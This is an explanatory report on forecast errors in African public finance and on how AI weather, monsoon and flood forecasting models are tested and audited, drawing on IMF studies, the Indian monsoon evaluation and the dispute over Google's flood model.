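A budget can be wrong even when the growth forecast is correct. If growth is 12 per cent but buoyancy is 0.9 instead of 1.1, the government collects 1,108 million, 24 million less than budgeted. The starting figure can also be wrong, because the ministry prepares the budget before the current year ends. If this year's revenue is 980 million and growth is 9 per cent, next year's revenue is 1,077 million, and the shortfall grows from 33 million to 55 million.

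### What happens to the missing money

A government with good credit can cover a shortfall of 33 million by borrowing until the next budget. That is harder for many African governments, which on average now spend 27 per cent of their revenue on interest, up from 19 per cent in 2019, according to allAfrica (2026). Donors are also less likely to cover it, since bilateral aid to Africa fell by nearly a quarter in 2025. A government that cannot cover the shortfall with loans or aid can pay its suppliers late, in effect borrowing from them, or cut spending during the year.

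Cuts fall on a small part of the budget. Suppose that 300 million of the planned 1,132 million goes on interest and 450 million on wages. The remaining 382 million pays for everything else, including medicines, fuel and roads, and a cut of 33 million takes 9 per cent of it. If officials notice an error of three percentage points in the growth forecast only halfway through the year, when half of that money has been spent, they have to cut the 33 million from the remaining 191 million, or 17 per cent.

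*Forecast Bias and Budget Credibility in Rwanda Senegal and Uganda* (Pathak, Cangiano and Desouve) compares the budgets that parliaments approved between 2000 and 2020 with the final accounts. When revenue fell short, governments mainly cut public investment and development spending. The paper also reviews an earlier study of 35 countries, whose governments spent almost 10 per cent less than planned. Capital spending was 18 per cent below plan, but current spending, which includes wages, was only 4 per cent below.

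### How far budget forecasts miss

Two decades ago, IMF economists first surveyed how poor countries forecast revenue. In *Revenue Forecasting—How is it done?*, Kyobe and Danninger (2005) described the process in 34 low-income countries, from the first estimate to the submission of the budget. More corrupt countries tended to have less formal and less transparent forecasting. Countries that had worked with the IMF had more formal procedures, but the public had no better access to the results. In a companion paper, Danninger, Kyobe and Cangiano (2005) studied interference, defined as a significant departure from a purely technical forecast. They argued that corruption helps to explain it, and their survey data broadly supported this.

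Both interference and honest mistakes can make forecasts too low as well as too high. In Senegal, Pathak and colleagues found that underestimates of revenue had become more common in recent years. Rwanda also tended to underestimate before it joined the East African customs union in 2009, whereas Uganda overestimated significantly after the global financial crisis. In all three countries the average error was well below 10 per cent. Most of the error came from external financing and non-tax revenue, while direct taxes such as income tax had the smallest errors. Better models of the domestic economy would do little to predict whether donors will pay on time.

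Kiendrebeogo and Gyesaw (2026), in *Fiscal Forecast Errors in East Africa*, found a more consistent bias. They studied eight members of the East African Community, plus the Central African Republic and Comoros, between 2000 and 2024, and compared each spring's IMF projections with the results published a year later. The budget balance was typically 1.5 to 2 per cent of GDP worse than projected. If the government in the example collects revenue of 15 per cent of GDP, an error of that size would be 100 to 133 million, three to four times the shortfall from the growth error.

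Overspending explained more of this than revenue shortfalls did. Indirect taxes, especially value-added tax (VAT) but also customs duties, accounted for 70 per cent of the revenue forecasting error. VAT receipts depend on imports, what people buy and how many firms comply, so a ministry can forecast GDP correctly and still get VAT receipts wrong. When governments reduced spending to correct a deficit, they cut investment and social spending 86 per cent of the time.

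The size of the other effects is less certain. Kiendrebeogo and Gyesaw describe the same regression result as both 0.03 percentage points of GDP and about 3 per cent of GDP, a hundredfold difference. The direction is clearer, as forecasts are more optimistic during booms, in commodity exporters and where budget institutions are weak.

### The cost of optimism

Optimistic forecasts might do little lasting harm if a government could reverse its mistakes by cutting spending later. To test this, researchers have to separate the effects of optimism from those of recessions, because any forecast made before an unexpected recession will look too optimistic afterwards, even if it did nothing to cause the recession.

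Beaudry and Willems (2018), in *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, used the IMF's staff rotation to separate optimism from bad luck. A mission chief leads the team that forecasts each country's growth, and the IMF moves chiefs between countries every few years. Some chiefs are consistently more optimistic than others. Beaudry and Willems identified 705 chiefs since 1990 and measured each chief's optimism in a country using only their forecasts for other countries. If a chief had worked on Albania, Rwanda and Thailand, the score for Rwanda came from the forecasts for Albania and Thailand, so bad luck in Rwanda could not affect it.

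Between 1990 and 2016, the IMF overestimated the next year's growth by 0.58 percentage points on average. It predicted only 258 of 1,094 recessions a year ahead, and forecast another 198 that did not happen. Overestimating average growth by one percentage point made a recession three years later about 8 percentage points more likely, against an overall frequency of 25 per cent. In the version of the study published in 2022, the same error lowered growth three years later by about one percentage point, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *The downside of great expectations* (2022). The effect was mostly in emerging and developing countries, which have fewer other forecasts to turn to.

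The likely mechanism is debt, which governments and private borrowers increased after more optimistic forecasts. Investment fell as a share of GDP. Mooney and de Soyres, also writing for the IMF, found that debt projections for low-income countries were too optimistic, often because the growth and budget forecasts behind them were.

This design is persuasive, but a chief's optimism explains little of any one forecast. A chief who was one point too optimistic elsewhere was only about 0.1 points too optimistic in the next country. Among emerging and developing countries alone, the link did not always pass the usual tests of strength, so the estimates for poor countries are less certain than those for the whole world.

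The average error is also small for a single budget. In the revenue formula, overestimating growth by 0.58 points would leave the example government about 6 million short out of 1,000 million. Large misses in individual years do more damage, as does borrowing based on several years of optimistic forecasts. Using the financing-gap model, described earlier, to justify loans from a growth target was a similar mistake.

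### AI in finance ministries and tax offices

In public finance, poorer countries have mostly adopted AI to collect taxes. The Ghana Revenue Authority credits its Publican AI system with an extra GH¢1 billion of customs revenue in April 2026 (allAfrica, *Ghana*, 2026). South Africa's tax service has used AI for a decade (Whitehead, *SARS Says Decade of AI Use Offers Lessons for Ramaphosa's AI Action*, 2026). In October 2026, the non-profit Development Gateway and the African Tax Administration Forum announced a project to help other revenue authorities adopt AI responsibly (Levanduski, *Unblocking Domestic Resource Mobilization through AI Tools*, 2026).

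Better tax collection can still lead to errors in a budget forecast. Ghana's "extra" billion is the difference between what customs collected and an estimate of what it would have collected without the system. A rise in imports or a weaker currency would also have increased receipts. Suppose the finance ministry took the April figure at face value and added GH¢12 billion to next year's forecast. If importers then found new ways to undervalue their goods and the gain halved, the budget would be GH¢6 billion short even if the growth forecast were correct.

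Finance ministries in richer countries have gone further. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* describes a GDP forecasting tool from Sweden's financial management authority that shows how much each input affects the result. It outperformed the official forecasts from before the pandemic. Brazil's treasury uses AI to sort local governments' spending into international categories, which cut the work from 1,000 hours to 8, with accuracy above 97 per cent. *Getting to grips with AI*, a review for the think tank ODI Global (Long, Botton and Nandakumar, 2025), reports that Türkiye was testing AI models of the treasury's cash flow in 2025.

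South Korea's dBrain+ system shows how much a high-capacity ministry can have in place before it adds AI. Since 2022 it has combined budgeting, government funds, debt and performance reviews. It connects 63 systems from 46 institutions, including the tax service, the procurement service and the central bank, and its AI modules search the combined data for financial risks. A ministry that bought the AI modules without those connections would have little data for them to analyze. The OECD gives no figures for the accuracy of the system's warnings.

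As of December 2026, there is no documented case of a low-income country's finance ministry using a supplier's AI forecast to set its budget. Kenya and Mozambique have announced that they intend to use AI in public finance. ITWeb Africa's *Kenya turns to AI to handle its finances* quotes a Kenyan official, Kiptoo, on the "potential" of AI in budgeting. *Mozambique to Bring AI Into Public Finance Management Under 2026–2035 Strategy* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Mozambique plans to do this under a ten-year strategy.

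Long and colleagues say poorer countries appear less often among the examples because advanced AI functions need a working digital finance system and good training data, and because there is little evidence yet on whether the benefits justify the cost. They also warn that governments could become locked in to the companies that supply their finance systems.

Language models are a partial exception because they need no finance system. Tax authorities in several lower-income countries already use chatbots to answer taxpayers' questions. Finance ministries have been more cautious about using language models to write budget reports, partly because it is unclear who would be responsible for a mistake. But an official with a deadline can ask a public chatbot for next year's growth rate. This would leave no contract or procurement record, so the lack of documented cases does not prove it never happens.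 A ministry could reduce the risk by requiring officials to record the source of every growth figure.

### Nowcasting in sub-Saharan Africa

Nowcasting estimates the state of the economy in the current quarter, before official figures are published. Official GDP figures arrive months late, and some countries publish no quarterly figures at all. In *Panel Nowcasting for Countries Whose Quarterly GDPs are Unavailable*, Akbal, Choi and colleagues (2023) pooled similar countries, using those with quarterly data to help estimate growth in those without.

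A nowcast uses indicators that appear sooner than GDP. One of the simplest methods, the bridge model, averages monthly indicators over a quarter and fits an equation to past growth. Suppose the fitted equation is:

GDP growth = 1 + 0.3 × growth in cement sales + 0.2 × growth in electricity use

If cement sales are up 5 per cent and electricity use is up 10 per cent, the nowcast is 1 + 1.5 + 2 = 4.5 per cent. An official could do this in a spreadsheet and explain it to a minister.

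IMF staff have promoted more complex methods for Africa. Barhoumi, Choi and colleagues (2022) built a machine-learning framework for sub-Saharan economies and tried it on several of them. According to the IMF's *Real-Time Economic Indicators Help Better Track Activity in Africa* (2022), it projected in 2020 that Botswana's output would shrink by about 20 per cent from a year earlier. The inputs included diamond prices and growth in two of Botswana's main export markets. The official figure, published that September, was a fall of 24 per cent. The model caught the turning point, which a forecast based on normal growth would have missed. But a budget office using it would still have been out by about four percentage points, and under the formula an error of that size lasting all year would come to 44 million for the example government. The IMF also held a workshop on the method with Botswana's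 central bank.

*GDP Nowcasting Performance of Traditional Econometric Models vs Machine-Learning Algorithms* (Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn, 2025) compared 18 models, and some combinations of them, in China, France, India, Mauritius, Türkiye and Vietnam. Traditional methods tended to outperform machine learning, and the bridge model did well in all six countries. In India and Türkiye, however, the best models were the simplest machine-learning ones, which are close relatives of ordinary regression. More than half of the world's countries have fewer than 100 GDP observations, which is too few for a complex model to distinguish lasting patterns from chance ones.

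None of the six is a low-income country, and the tests assumed that every monthly indicator was already available, which would rarely be true in a small statistical office. Still, shorter and patchier data would probably favour simple models even more. IMF researchers keep adding methods. *Nowcasting Growth Using the Bayesian Structural Time Series Model* (Lee, 2026), for example, presents a model for Tanzania. A ministry offered one of these newer models should ask how its errors compare with those of a bridge model.

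A nowcast helps a budget office mainly by giving it more time. If the example government noticed its shortfall after three months instead of six, it could spread the cut of 33 million over 287 million of remaining spending, which would make it a 12 per cent cut instead of 17 per cent. However, the tax authority counts its receipts every month. The budget assumed that revenue would grow by 13.2 per cent, so if first-quarter receipts are up by only 9.9 per cent on the same quarter a year earlier, the ministry can detect a likely shortfall without a GDP model. That comparison is the baseline a supplier's nowcast has to beat.

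### Chile's panels and political optimism

One argument for using an outside forecast is that it should protect the budget from politicians. A government facing an election can promise more if it forecasts more growth, while an outside forecaster is not running for office. Britain created its Office for Budget Responsibility after the 2010 election mainly to end government interference in forecasts, according to *Electoral cycles in macroeconomic forecasts*.

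Chile is the usual example of success. The government earns a large part of its revenue from copper, whose price swings widely. Since the early 2000s it has based its spending limit on the revenue it would collect if copper were at its long-run price and the economy at its trend level. Two panels of independent experts estimate that price and trend level. Each expert submits figures separately, and the finance ministry averages them after dropping the highest and the lowest.

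Suppose the state earns 200 million for every dollar in the price of a pound of copper. At $3 a pound, it collects 600 million. If the panel puts the long-run price at $2, the government may spend 400 million and must save the other 200 million. When the price falls to $1.50, it collects only 300 million, but it can draw on its savings to keep spending 400 million. Beaudry and Willems cite the economist Jeffrey Frankel's argument that roughly this happened in Chile, which could support its economy during the global financial crisis because it had budgeted on a cautious copper price.

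This evidence comes from one country, which also had savings, a spending rule and ministers who mostly followed it, so the panels were not the only cause of its success. But the panels differ usefully from a forecast bought from a supplier because the experts work separately, the method is simple enough for anyone to check, and the ministry has to use the result.

Suppose five forecasters are each right on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A minister who always picks the highest of the five forecasts will get a figure about 2.3 points too high on average, which overstates revenue in the example budget by 25 million. None of the forecasters is biased, so replacing them with five AI models would not help. The bias comes from the minister's choice, which Chile's rule removes by averaging the forecasts.

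The IMF's record also weakens the claim that outsiders are naturally less optimistic. Its staff have no votes to win in the countries they cover, but their forecasts were too optimistic on average, and Beaudry and Willems suggest that the institution may hesitate to "rock the boat" by predicting recessions. Its forecasts are not fully independent of governments' forecasts, because staff discuss them with national officials. Kiendrebeogo and Gyesaw compared the errors in IMF projections with those in the government's own figures for 18 budgets and found a correlation between 0.8 and 0.9, so the two forecasts tended to be wrong together. This limits the IMF's value as a second opinion, although surveys found that 64 per cent of national authorities used its forecasts to check their own.

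An AI supplier would have other reasons to please its client. If it wants its contract renewed, it may find that the finance minister prefers good news, and if it offers several models, it can let the minister choose among them. An outside forecast also lets the minister blame the supplier for spending cuts.

Even with a realistic growth forecast, a government can manipulate the other numbers in the formula. If an independent panel fixes growth at 9 per cent, a minister who wants the original budget can raise the assumed buoyancy from 1.1 to 1.47 and still announce revenue of 1,132 million. Governments can also spend more than they budgeted, and in East Africa this overspending did more damage than revenue shortfalls.

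A cautious forecast also has drawbacks. If the ministry plans for 1,050 million and collects 1,099 million, clinics will have gone without medicines the country could afford, and the government may spend the extra 49 million without a full debate in parliament. These drawbacks are usually less harmful than a sudden cut. Willems told the American Economic Association that "it's better to be surprised to the upside", and that follow-up research had found a small benefit from excessive caution.

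## Checking a forecast when local records are sparse

A finance ministry can check a growth forecast against the tax receipts it counts every month, but a weather service checking a rainfall forecast may have no working rain gauge near the farms it serves. Africa's weather station density is only about 12 per cent of what the WMO recommends, according to UNU-INWEH's *Bridging the Gap* (2025). AI weather models are the best case for studying this problem because researchers have tested them more than other AI forecasts, both in India, which has long rainfall records, and in Africa, where records are scarce.

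### How AI weather models learn

Conventional forecasts come from physical models, which solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture on a supercomputer. An AI weather model replaces most or all of those equations with a neural network. In training, developers give the network the state of the global atmosphere at one moment and adjust it so that its estimate for a few hours later, often six, matches the historical record as closely as possible. To forecast further ahead, the network takes its own output as the next input. A 10-day forecast in six-hour steps takes 40 steps, and errors can build up from one step to the next.

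A trained network runs in minutes on a single graphics processor and can be 10,000 to 50,000 times faster than a physical model, according to *MAUSAM* (Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri, 2025). A weather service without a supercomputer can therefore run one itself. Some low-income countries could gain a lot, because their next-day forecasts were worse than week-ahead forecasts in rich countries, according to research cited in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026).

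The historical record is usually ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather known as a reanalysis. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes it by running a physical model over past decades and repeatedly correcting it with observations. ERA5 stays close to the real weather where observations are plentiful, but it is mostly the physical model's estimate where they are few.

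ERA5 is particularly weak on rainfall. It uses no rainfall measurements from India, according to Gupta and colleagues. Its rainfall data for Africa have known biases because there are too few observations, according to *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (Nath, Sow and colleagues, 2026). A network trained on ERA5 learns these biases along with the real weather.

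The coarse grid adds another error. Most current global AI models divide the world into boxes about 25 kilometres wide, but much of Africa's rain falls in much smaller storms. If a storm 5 kilometres across drops 50 millimetres of rain on the farms in 4 per cent of a box and the rest of the box stays dry, the average for the box is 2 millimetres.

An AI model also needs current observations to start each forecast. Nath and colleagues point to growing evidence that AI forecasts lose accuracy at least as steeply as physics-based ones as observations become sparser. A government that adopts an AI model therefore still needs weather stations.

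### Scoring against a reconstruction

A supplier can score its forecasts against ERA5 anywhere on Earth, even where there are no gauges. But a model trained on ERA5 has also learned ERA5's errors, which this test treats as truth. Gupta and colleagues compared seven AI models' forecasts of temperature and wind over India in 2022 with ERA5 and with readings from 458 weather stations. The errors were 15 to 45 per cent larger against the stations. If a supplier reports a typical temperature error of 1.5 degrees against ERA5, a similar gap would make the error against thermometers 1.7 to 2.2 degrees.

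Some of this gap is unavoidable, since a thermometer measures one spot and the model estimates an average for a whole grid box. Gupta and colleagues also suspect that India's rain gauges record too little rain. Still, they found that the models forecast more light rain and less moderate and heavy rain than the gauges recorded. That matters for flood warnings, and a test against ERA5 alone would have hidden much of it.

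### The Indian monsoon test

In a much more demanding check, Masiwal and colleagues tested six AI models and ECMWF's physical model to help India's agriculture ministry choose the models for its 2025 monsoon messages to farmers.

They first defined the monsoon's arrival in a way that suited planting. The monsoon "arrives" in a place on the first day of the first five-day wet spell after 2 June that brings at least as much rain as a typical wet spell there. An older definition also required that no long dry spell follow within 30 days, so a model applying it five days before the rains would have had to forecast 35 days ahead. The team replaced that condition with the 2 June cut-off, the median date on which the monsoon reaches Kerala, in the far south. The cut-off removed about 74 per cent of false starts, but the new definition misses any monsoon that arrives in May.

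The team checked the forecasts against Indian gauge data that go back to 1901 and come from a fixed network of 1,380 stations. They averaged the data over boxes about 400 kilometres wide, ten of which cover the central farming region. The baseline was the average arrival date in each box.

The team then produced hindcasts, starting two forecasts a week from early May in each year. These start dates did not depend on when the rains came, just as a forecaster in May has to work without knowing that date. Many earlier studies started their forecasts shortly before a known event, so they had little chance of recording a false alarm.

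The table gives the results for 2025, when the messages went out, for the two AI models the team chose. AIFS comes from ECMWF, and NeuralGCM is a Google model that combines a neural network with physical equations. The false-alarm rate is false alarms divided by the sum of false alarms and correct forecasts of no arrival. A predicted date counts as a false alarm if it is off by more than three days, or five days for the longer lead time. The miss rate is the share of arrivals that the model failed to forecast at all.

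| Lead time | Forecast | Average error (days) | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 days | Historical average | 6.0 | 17.5% | 39.0% |
| 1–15 days | AIFS | 2.3 | 3.8% | 18.5% |
| 1–15 days | NeuralGCM | 2.5 | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| 16–30 days | Historical average | 6.0 | 28.6% | 17.6% |
| 16–30 days | AIFS | 6.8 | 34.0% | 23.9% |
| 16–30 days | NeuralGCM | 4.9 | 29.9% | 11.8% |

Up to 15 days ahead, AIFS and NeuralGCM both cut the average error by more than half. Beyond 15 days, AIFS was worse than the historical average on all three measures, while NeuralGCM had smaller errors and fewer misses but slightly more false alarms.

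These scores come from one unusual season, when heavy rain reached southern India in late May and central India then stayed dry for almost three weeks. The historical average does badly in such a year. Between 2019 and 2024, most models beat it by about two days at lead times up to 15 days, and had little or no advantage at longer lead times. When the team added the years 1965 to 1978, the models looked better because the historical average was about a day less accurate over the longer period. A supplier could make its forecast look more skilful by choosing unusual years for the test.

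No model was best on every measure and in every region, so the team also considered whether the ministry could use each one. GenCast, another Google model, scored well but needed roughly 100 times as much computing as the others, too much for long tests. GraphCast, also from Google, had too little skill several weeks ahead. FuXi sometimes forecast no monsoon at all for a whole summer, and only the developers of FuXi-S2S, a related model, could run it. The team avoided sending messages to areas where arrival dates varied a lot within one box, or where dry spells often followed the first rains.

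### How many seasons a test needs

The monsoon arrives once a year, so six years of forecasts give six arrivals in each place. Suppose a forecast is right in 60 per cent of seasons. The probability that it is right in at least five of six is:

6 × 0.6⁵ × 0.4 + 0.6⁶ = 0.187 + 0.047 = 0.23

A mediocre forecast has almost a one-in-four chance of producing a record that a supplier could advertise as 83 per cent accurate. Over 20 seasons, its chance of being right at least 17 times is under 2 per cent.

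Choosing between suppliers makes the problem worse. If five suppliers each offer a forecast that is right 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them gets five or more of the six seasons right is about 73 per cent. A ministry that picks the supplier with the best record will probably find that its later forecasts are less accurate than that record suggested.

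Forecasts for ten neighbouring grid boxes over six years provide fewer than 60 independent tests. One late monsoon can delay the rains in all ten, and a model that misses it will be wrong ten times for the same reason.

Testing a model on earlier years helps only if it was not trained on them. Developers trained AIFS on data from 1979 to 2022, which left only 2023 and 2024 as recent years for a clean test. Because its weights are public, Masiwal and colleagues could also run it for 1965 to 1978, which added 14 test years. They warn that sparse satellite observations make the starting conditions for those years less accurate, so the test may understate how well the model performs today.

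They had no such option with FuXi-S2S. Its developers have not released its code or weights, only a set of past forecasts for 2002 to 2021, and the model was trained on data up to 2016. The team could test it on just three recent years. Up to 15 days ahead, it did better than the historical average on error size, false alarms and misses, but its probabilities were worse than the historical frequencies. It did better over a longer period that included its training years. This could be because three years were too few to judge it, or because it had been trained on data from the earlier years.

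With open weights, the team could have also tested the model on 2022 to 2024, doubling the number of test years outside its training data, and the ministry could have considered using it. Testing it on 1965 to 1978 would still not have been fair, because its training data went back to 1950.

India could run these tests because it had old rainfall data. A country whose records from the 1960s exist only on paper would have to digitise them first. That may be more practical than waiting 14 years for new seasons, and the records would be useful for testing every later model not trained on those years.

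### When 60 per cent means 40 per cent

Models that give probabilities usually run many forecasts from slightly different starting points or with random variations. If the monsoon arrives within a given five-day period in 30 of 50 runs, the forecast probability is 60 per cent. Masiwal and colleagues found that all the models that gave probabilities were overconfident.

Overconfidence can make a ministry act at a loss, as in the grain example, but only if the forecast probability is above the ministry's threshold for acting and the actual frequency is below it. Suppose that protecting a district against drought costs $5 million and prevents a loss of $10 million, so the threshold is 0.5. If droughts follow only 40 per cent of forecasts of 0.6, the ministry pays $5 million each time to avoid an average loss of $4 million. With a threshold of 0.3 or 0.7, the same error would not change the decision.

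If events forecast at a probability of 0.6 happen only 40% of the time, the ministry can correct the error by treating every forecast of 0.6 as 0.4, but it needs a record of past forecasts and outcomes to find the right figure. After 25 forecasts of 0.6, the observed frequency would typically be within about 0.1 of the true one, which is just enough to tell 0.4 from 0.6. If a seasonal forecast gave 0.6 once every two years, collecting 25 of them would take 50 years.

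A forecast's overall score mixes this kind of error with a more serious one, the inability to distinguish dangerous seasons from safe ones. Suppose a forecaster has issued 100 forecasts:

| Forecast probability of drought | Number of seasons | Droughts that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 5 |

The Brier score (lower is better) is 0.185 for these forecasts. Droughts occurred in 25 of the 100 seasons, and a forecaster who always gave 0.25 would score 0.1875. The forecasts therefore look almost worthless. But if the ministry replaces 0.6 with 0.4, the score falls to 0.165. Statisticians write the original score as:

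score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

0.185 = 0.020 − 0.0225 + 0.1875

Miscalibration is the part of a forecast's score that correcting its probabilities removes. Discrimination is how much better the corrected forecast scores than the historical frequency, and uncertainty is the score of the historical frequency. A ministry can use its own records to reduce miscalibration, but this correction cannot add discrimination. For example, if an event happens in a quarter of years, a forecaster who gives it a probability of 0.25 every year is perfectly calibrated but does not help the ministry decide when to act.

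### Three rainfall records for Africa

Nath and colleagues, most of whom belong to the South African research organisation AfriClimate AI, applied this split to rainfall forecasts for the whole of Africa. They compared three Google models, GraphCast, GenCast and FGN, with ECMWF's physical model. They scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score from a yes-or-no event to an amount. For every possible amount of rain, CRPS takes the forecast probability that rainfall stays below that amount and compares it with the outcome, which is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. It then adds up the squared differences. They corrected every model's probabilities in the same way and compared the resulting scores.

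The correction needs local outcomes, which are scarce, so the team pooled the places in each climate zone and fitted one correction per zone. This gives far more data, but it assumes that forecasts go wrong in the same way across the zone. The team acknowledges that this assumption is doubtful where the climate changes sharply, as in the Ethiopian Highlands.

The team also had no single ground truth and used three rainfall datasets that blend satellite estimates with gauge readings. IMERG comes from the American and Japanese space agencies, CHIRPS from the University of California, Santa Barbara, and RFEv2 from the US weather agency, which developed it for FEWS NET's famine warnings. Machefer and colleagues also use CHIRPS in their hunger model.

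The result depended on which rainfall dataset the forecasts were checked against. Averaged over all of Africa, the AI models beat the physical model against IMERG but did not differ significantly from it against RFEv2. Against CHIRPS, every model except GraphCast was worse than the historical average. Much of the disagreement came from dry areas, where CHIRPS has known faults. For example, it records zero rain wherever the long-term average is zero, which may have raised GraphCast's score because GraphCast tends to make a firm forecast of no rain. In areas with significant rainfall, the AI models did better than the physical one against all three datasets. A supplier that published only its IMERG scores would therefore give an accurate picture of wet areas but overstate performance across the continent as a whole.

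The median gain over the physical model was about 5 per cent, but this counts only places where the difference was statistically significant, so the gain for a randomly chosen district is probably smaller. With IMERG, these places were more than half of the total in most seasons and lead times, but with CHIRPS they were only about a quarter at best. The maps of gains by region use only 2024 and 2025, to avoid years in the models' training data, so their sample is small.

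Measured against IMERG, the gains reached 7 to 10 per cent in parts of eastern and southern Africa and 3 to 5 per cent in the Congo Basin, where observations are especially sparse. Around Cameroon and Gabon, the gain during the June to September rains was above 15 per cent one day ahead but fell to between 2 and 5 per cent at longer lead times. Those months were the hardest to forecast. The physical model lost its advantage over the historical average after five to seven days, and the AI models lost theirs after about seven days against two of the three datasets.

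The physical model was the most accurate in dry areas above 2,000 metres, whether checked against CHIRPS or RFEv2. Its grid cells have been about 9 kilometres wide since 2023, so it represents mountains better. In rainy areas at that height, the models performed about equally well. A weather service in a mountainous country therefore has reason to run its own comparison before replacing a physical forecast.

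Google's philanthropic arm funded the study, which evaluates Google's models, but had no role in the design or analysis. The paper lists public sources for the observations and model weights, so another team could repeat the test. It does not separately examine how the models perform on extreme rainfall, which a flood agency would most need to know.

### The dispute over Google's flood model

Google's flood forecasts show how much a score can depend on the tester's choices. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI model that forecasts river flow, including on rivers with no gauge. Google publishes the forecasts free for more than 80 countries. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts* (2023), reports that the model was about as reliable five days ahead as existing global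 systems were for the current day, and that it brought forecasts in Africa close to the standard available in Europe.

In *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026) re-scored the model using Google's code and results for 5,065 rivers with gauges. They examined its estimates of current flow, which should be easier to get right than forecasts, and objected to four choices in the original test.

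A 10-year flood is a flow that a river reaches once in ten years on average. Google's team chose to calculate that level separately for the observed flows and for the model's flows. Suppose a river's real 10-year level is 1,000 cubic metres a second and the model always estimates 80 per cent of the true flow, so its own 10-year level is 800. In a flood of 1,100, the model estimates 880, which counts as a detection against its own level but a miss against the observed level.

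Both methods are useful. A warning based on the model's own levels would have worked in this example, and a river without a gauge has no observed levels to use instead. But an engineer deciding whether a flood will overtop an embankment needs the real flow, and an estimate of 880 would be dangerously low. Li and colleagues accept that separate levels can be legitimate, but argue that claims about real-world warnings need to be tested against observations.

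Li and colleagues also objected to the timing rule used by Google's team, which counted a flood as correctly detected if the model was within two days of it. That is very lenient for an estimate of current conditions, since a warning that a flood is happening today could count as correct two days after the water arrived. They instead required a match on the same day, which is harsh. If a river crosses the flood level at 11 p.m. and the model puts the crossing at 1 a.m. the next day, the result counts as both a missed flood and a false alarm. For five-year floods, the stricter timing alone cut the typical F1 score, which combines missed floods and false alarms, from about 0.42 to below 0.20. A one-day tolerance would be a reasonable compromise, and anyone can calculate the scores for it from the published data.

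The third objection is harder to answer. The original paper claimed that Google's model was reliable for extreme floods but tested it only on floods with return periods of up to ten years. The table shows how the model performed on rarer floods under both sets of rules, with all rivers pooled.

| Flood size | Missed floods, original rules | False alarms as a share of alarms, original rules | Missed floods, strict rules | False alarms as a share of alarms, strict rules |
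|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year | 66% | 68% | 94% | 93% |
| 50-year | 79% | 79% | 95% | 98% |
| 100-year | 86% | 83% | 94% | 99% |

Even under Google's own rules, the model missed four out of five 50-year floods. The false alarms are less serious than they seem, because a 100-year flood begins on roughly one day in 36,500, so an alarm that is right 1 per cent of the time still raises the estimated risk several hundredfold. That could justify phoning someone upstream, but not an evacuation. The rarity of such floods does not excuse the misses, though the evidence on them is also limited, as only about 260 of the rivers had a 100-year flood on record.

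Li and colleagues' last objection was that Google's team compared their model with GloFAS, a global flood forecasting system, whereas many countries use models adjusted to their own rivers, which often do better. Google's model still beat GloFAS under both sets of rules. For a government with no river model of its own, GloFAS may be the realistic alternative, and in that case it is the right benchmark.

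If the model is scored under the original rules, the most a ministry should spend on a 10-year flood alarm, by the cost-loss rule, is 32 per cent of the loss it would prevent, but under the strict rules the limit is only 7 per cent. A flood agency therefore has to decide how late a warning can be and still help, and then score the model by that standard on its own rivers.

Google's team replied in a 2026 comment. Machefer and colleagues cite both sides and see the debate as a lesson in the consequences of lacking continuous oversight, reproducibility and expert input. Google deserves some credit for reproducibility, because Li and colleagues could not have made their case without its published code and results. But the independent check only appeared two years after the original paper, when the forecasts were already public in dozens of countries. Nearing and Cohen explain in *The next chapter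 in flood resilience* that Google has also released the hydrology model's code so that national services can build it into their own systems.

### What an auditor needs

In both the Indian test and the flood dispute, outsiders could check a forecast because they had evidence that many suppliers keep to themselves.

| Evidence | Use in an audit | Effect of secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Archive of forecasts as issued, with dates | Scoring what users actually received | The supplier can quote its successes and leave out its failures |
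| Version history, with training years | Finding clean test years and matching each score to a version | A good record may belong to a model no longer in use |
| Model weights, or hindcasts from the current version | Testing on decades of past seasons | The auditor has to wait for new seasons |
| Local outcomes, such as gauge readings | Scoring against local conditions | Nobody outside the agency can check the forecast |

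Governments, rather than suppliers, often control the local records needed to check a forecast. A weather service that sells its rainfall data or keeps them confidential therefore makes it harder for universities in its own country to test a foreign forecast.

Version history matters because forecasts can change even when the supplier truthfully reports that it has not changed the AI model. Many AI models start each forecast from ECMWF's estimate of current conditions, and their developers often fine-tune them on past estimates. Nath and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuned models can become less accurate after ECMWF upgrades its physical model.

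The years a model was trained on matter more with each new release, because developers want to use the latest data and may train on a year previously used for testing. A score for that year then no longer shows how well the model forecasts. Nath and colleagues suggest agreeing on years that developers leave out of training, or judging models mainly on forecasts made in real time.

A public archive can do part of this work for agencies that cannot run the models. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the WMO supports. It holds 10-day forecasts from physical, AI and combined models, all started on the same 122 dates in 2024, a year chosen to avoid the training data of many AI models. Contributors can add forecasts but cannot alter those already in the archive. A national service could download the forecasts for its own territory and score them against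 its own gauges. None of the 11 contributing institutions is in Africa. A single year is too short to judge forecasts of seasonal rains, so the archive is more useful for daily weather, which gives many more events to score.

Hindcasts, which are forecasts for past dates, are a partial substitute for a model's weights. A company can protect its model by releasing only hindcasts, as FuXi-S2S's developers did, but the auditor then has to accept the years the company chose and trust that nobody adjusted the model after seeing the outcomes. With the weights, the auditor can choose the years and run the forecasts independently.

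An agency can gather some of the evidence without the supplier's help by saving every forecast on the day it arrives, with any version number, and later recording the outcome beside it. A single season of weekly dengue forecasts would provide enough entries for a first check, although neighbouring weeks are not independent. Yearly harvest forecasts accumulate too slowly for this, so the agency needs to ask for hindcasts before it signs the contract.

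## Over-reliance on forecasts and the loss of staff skill

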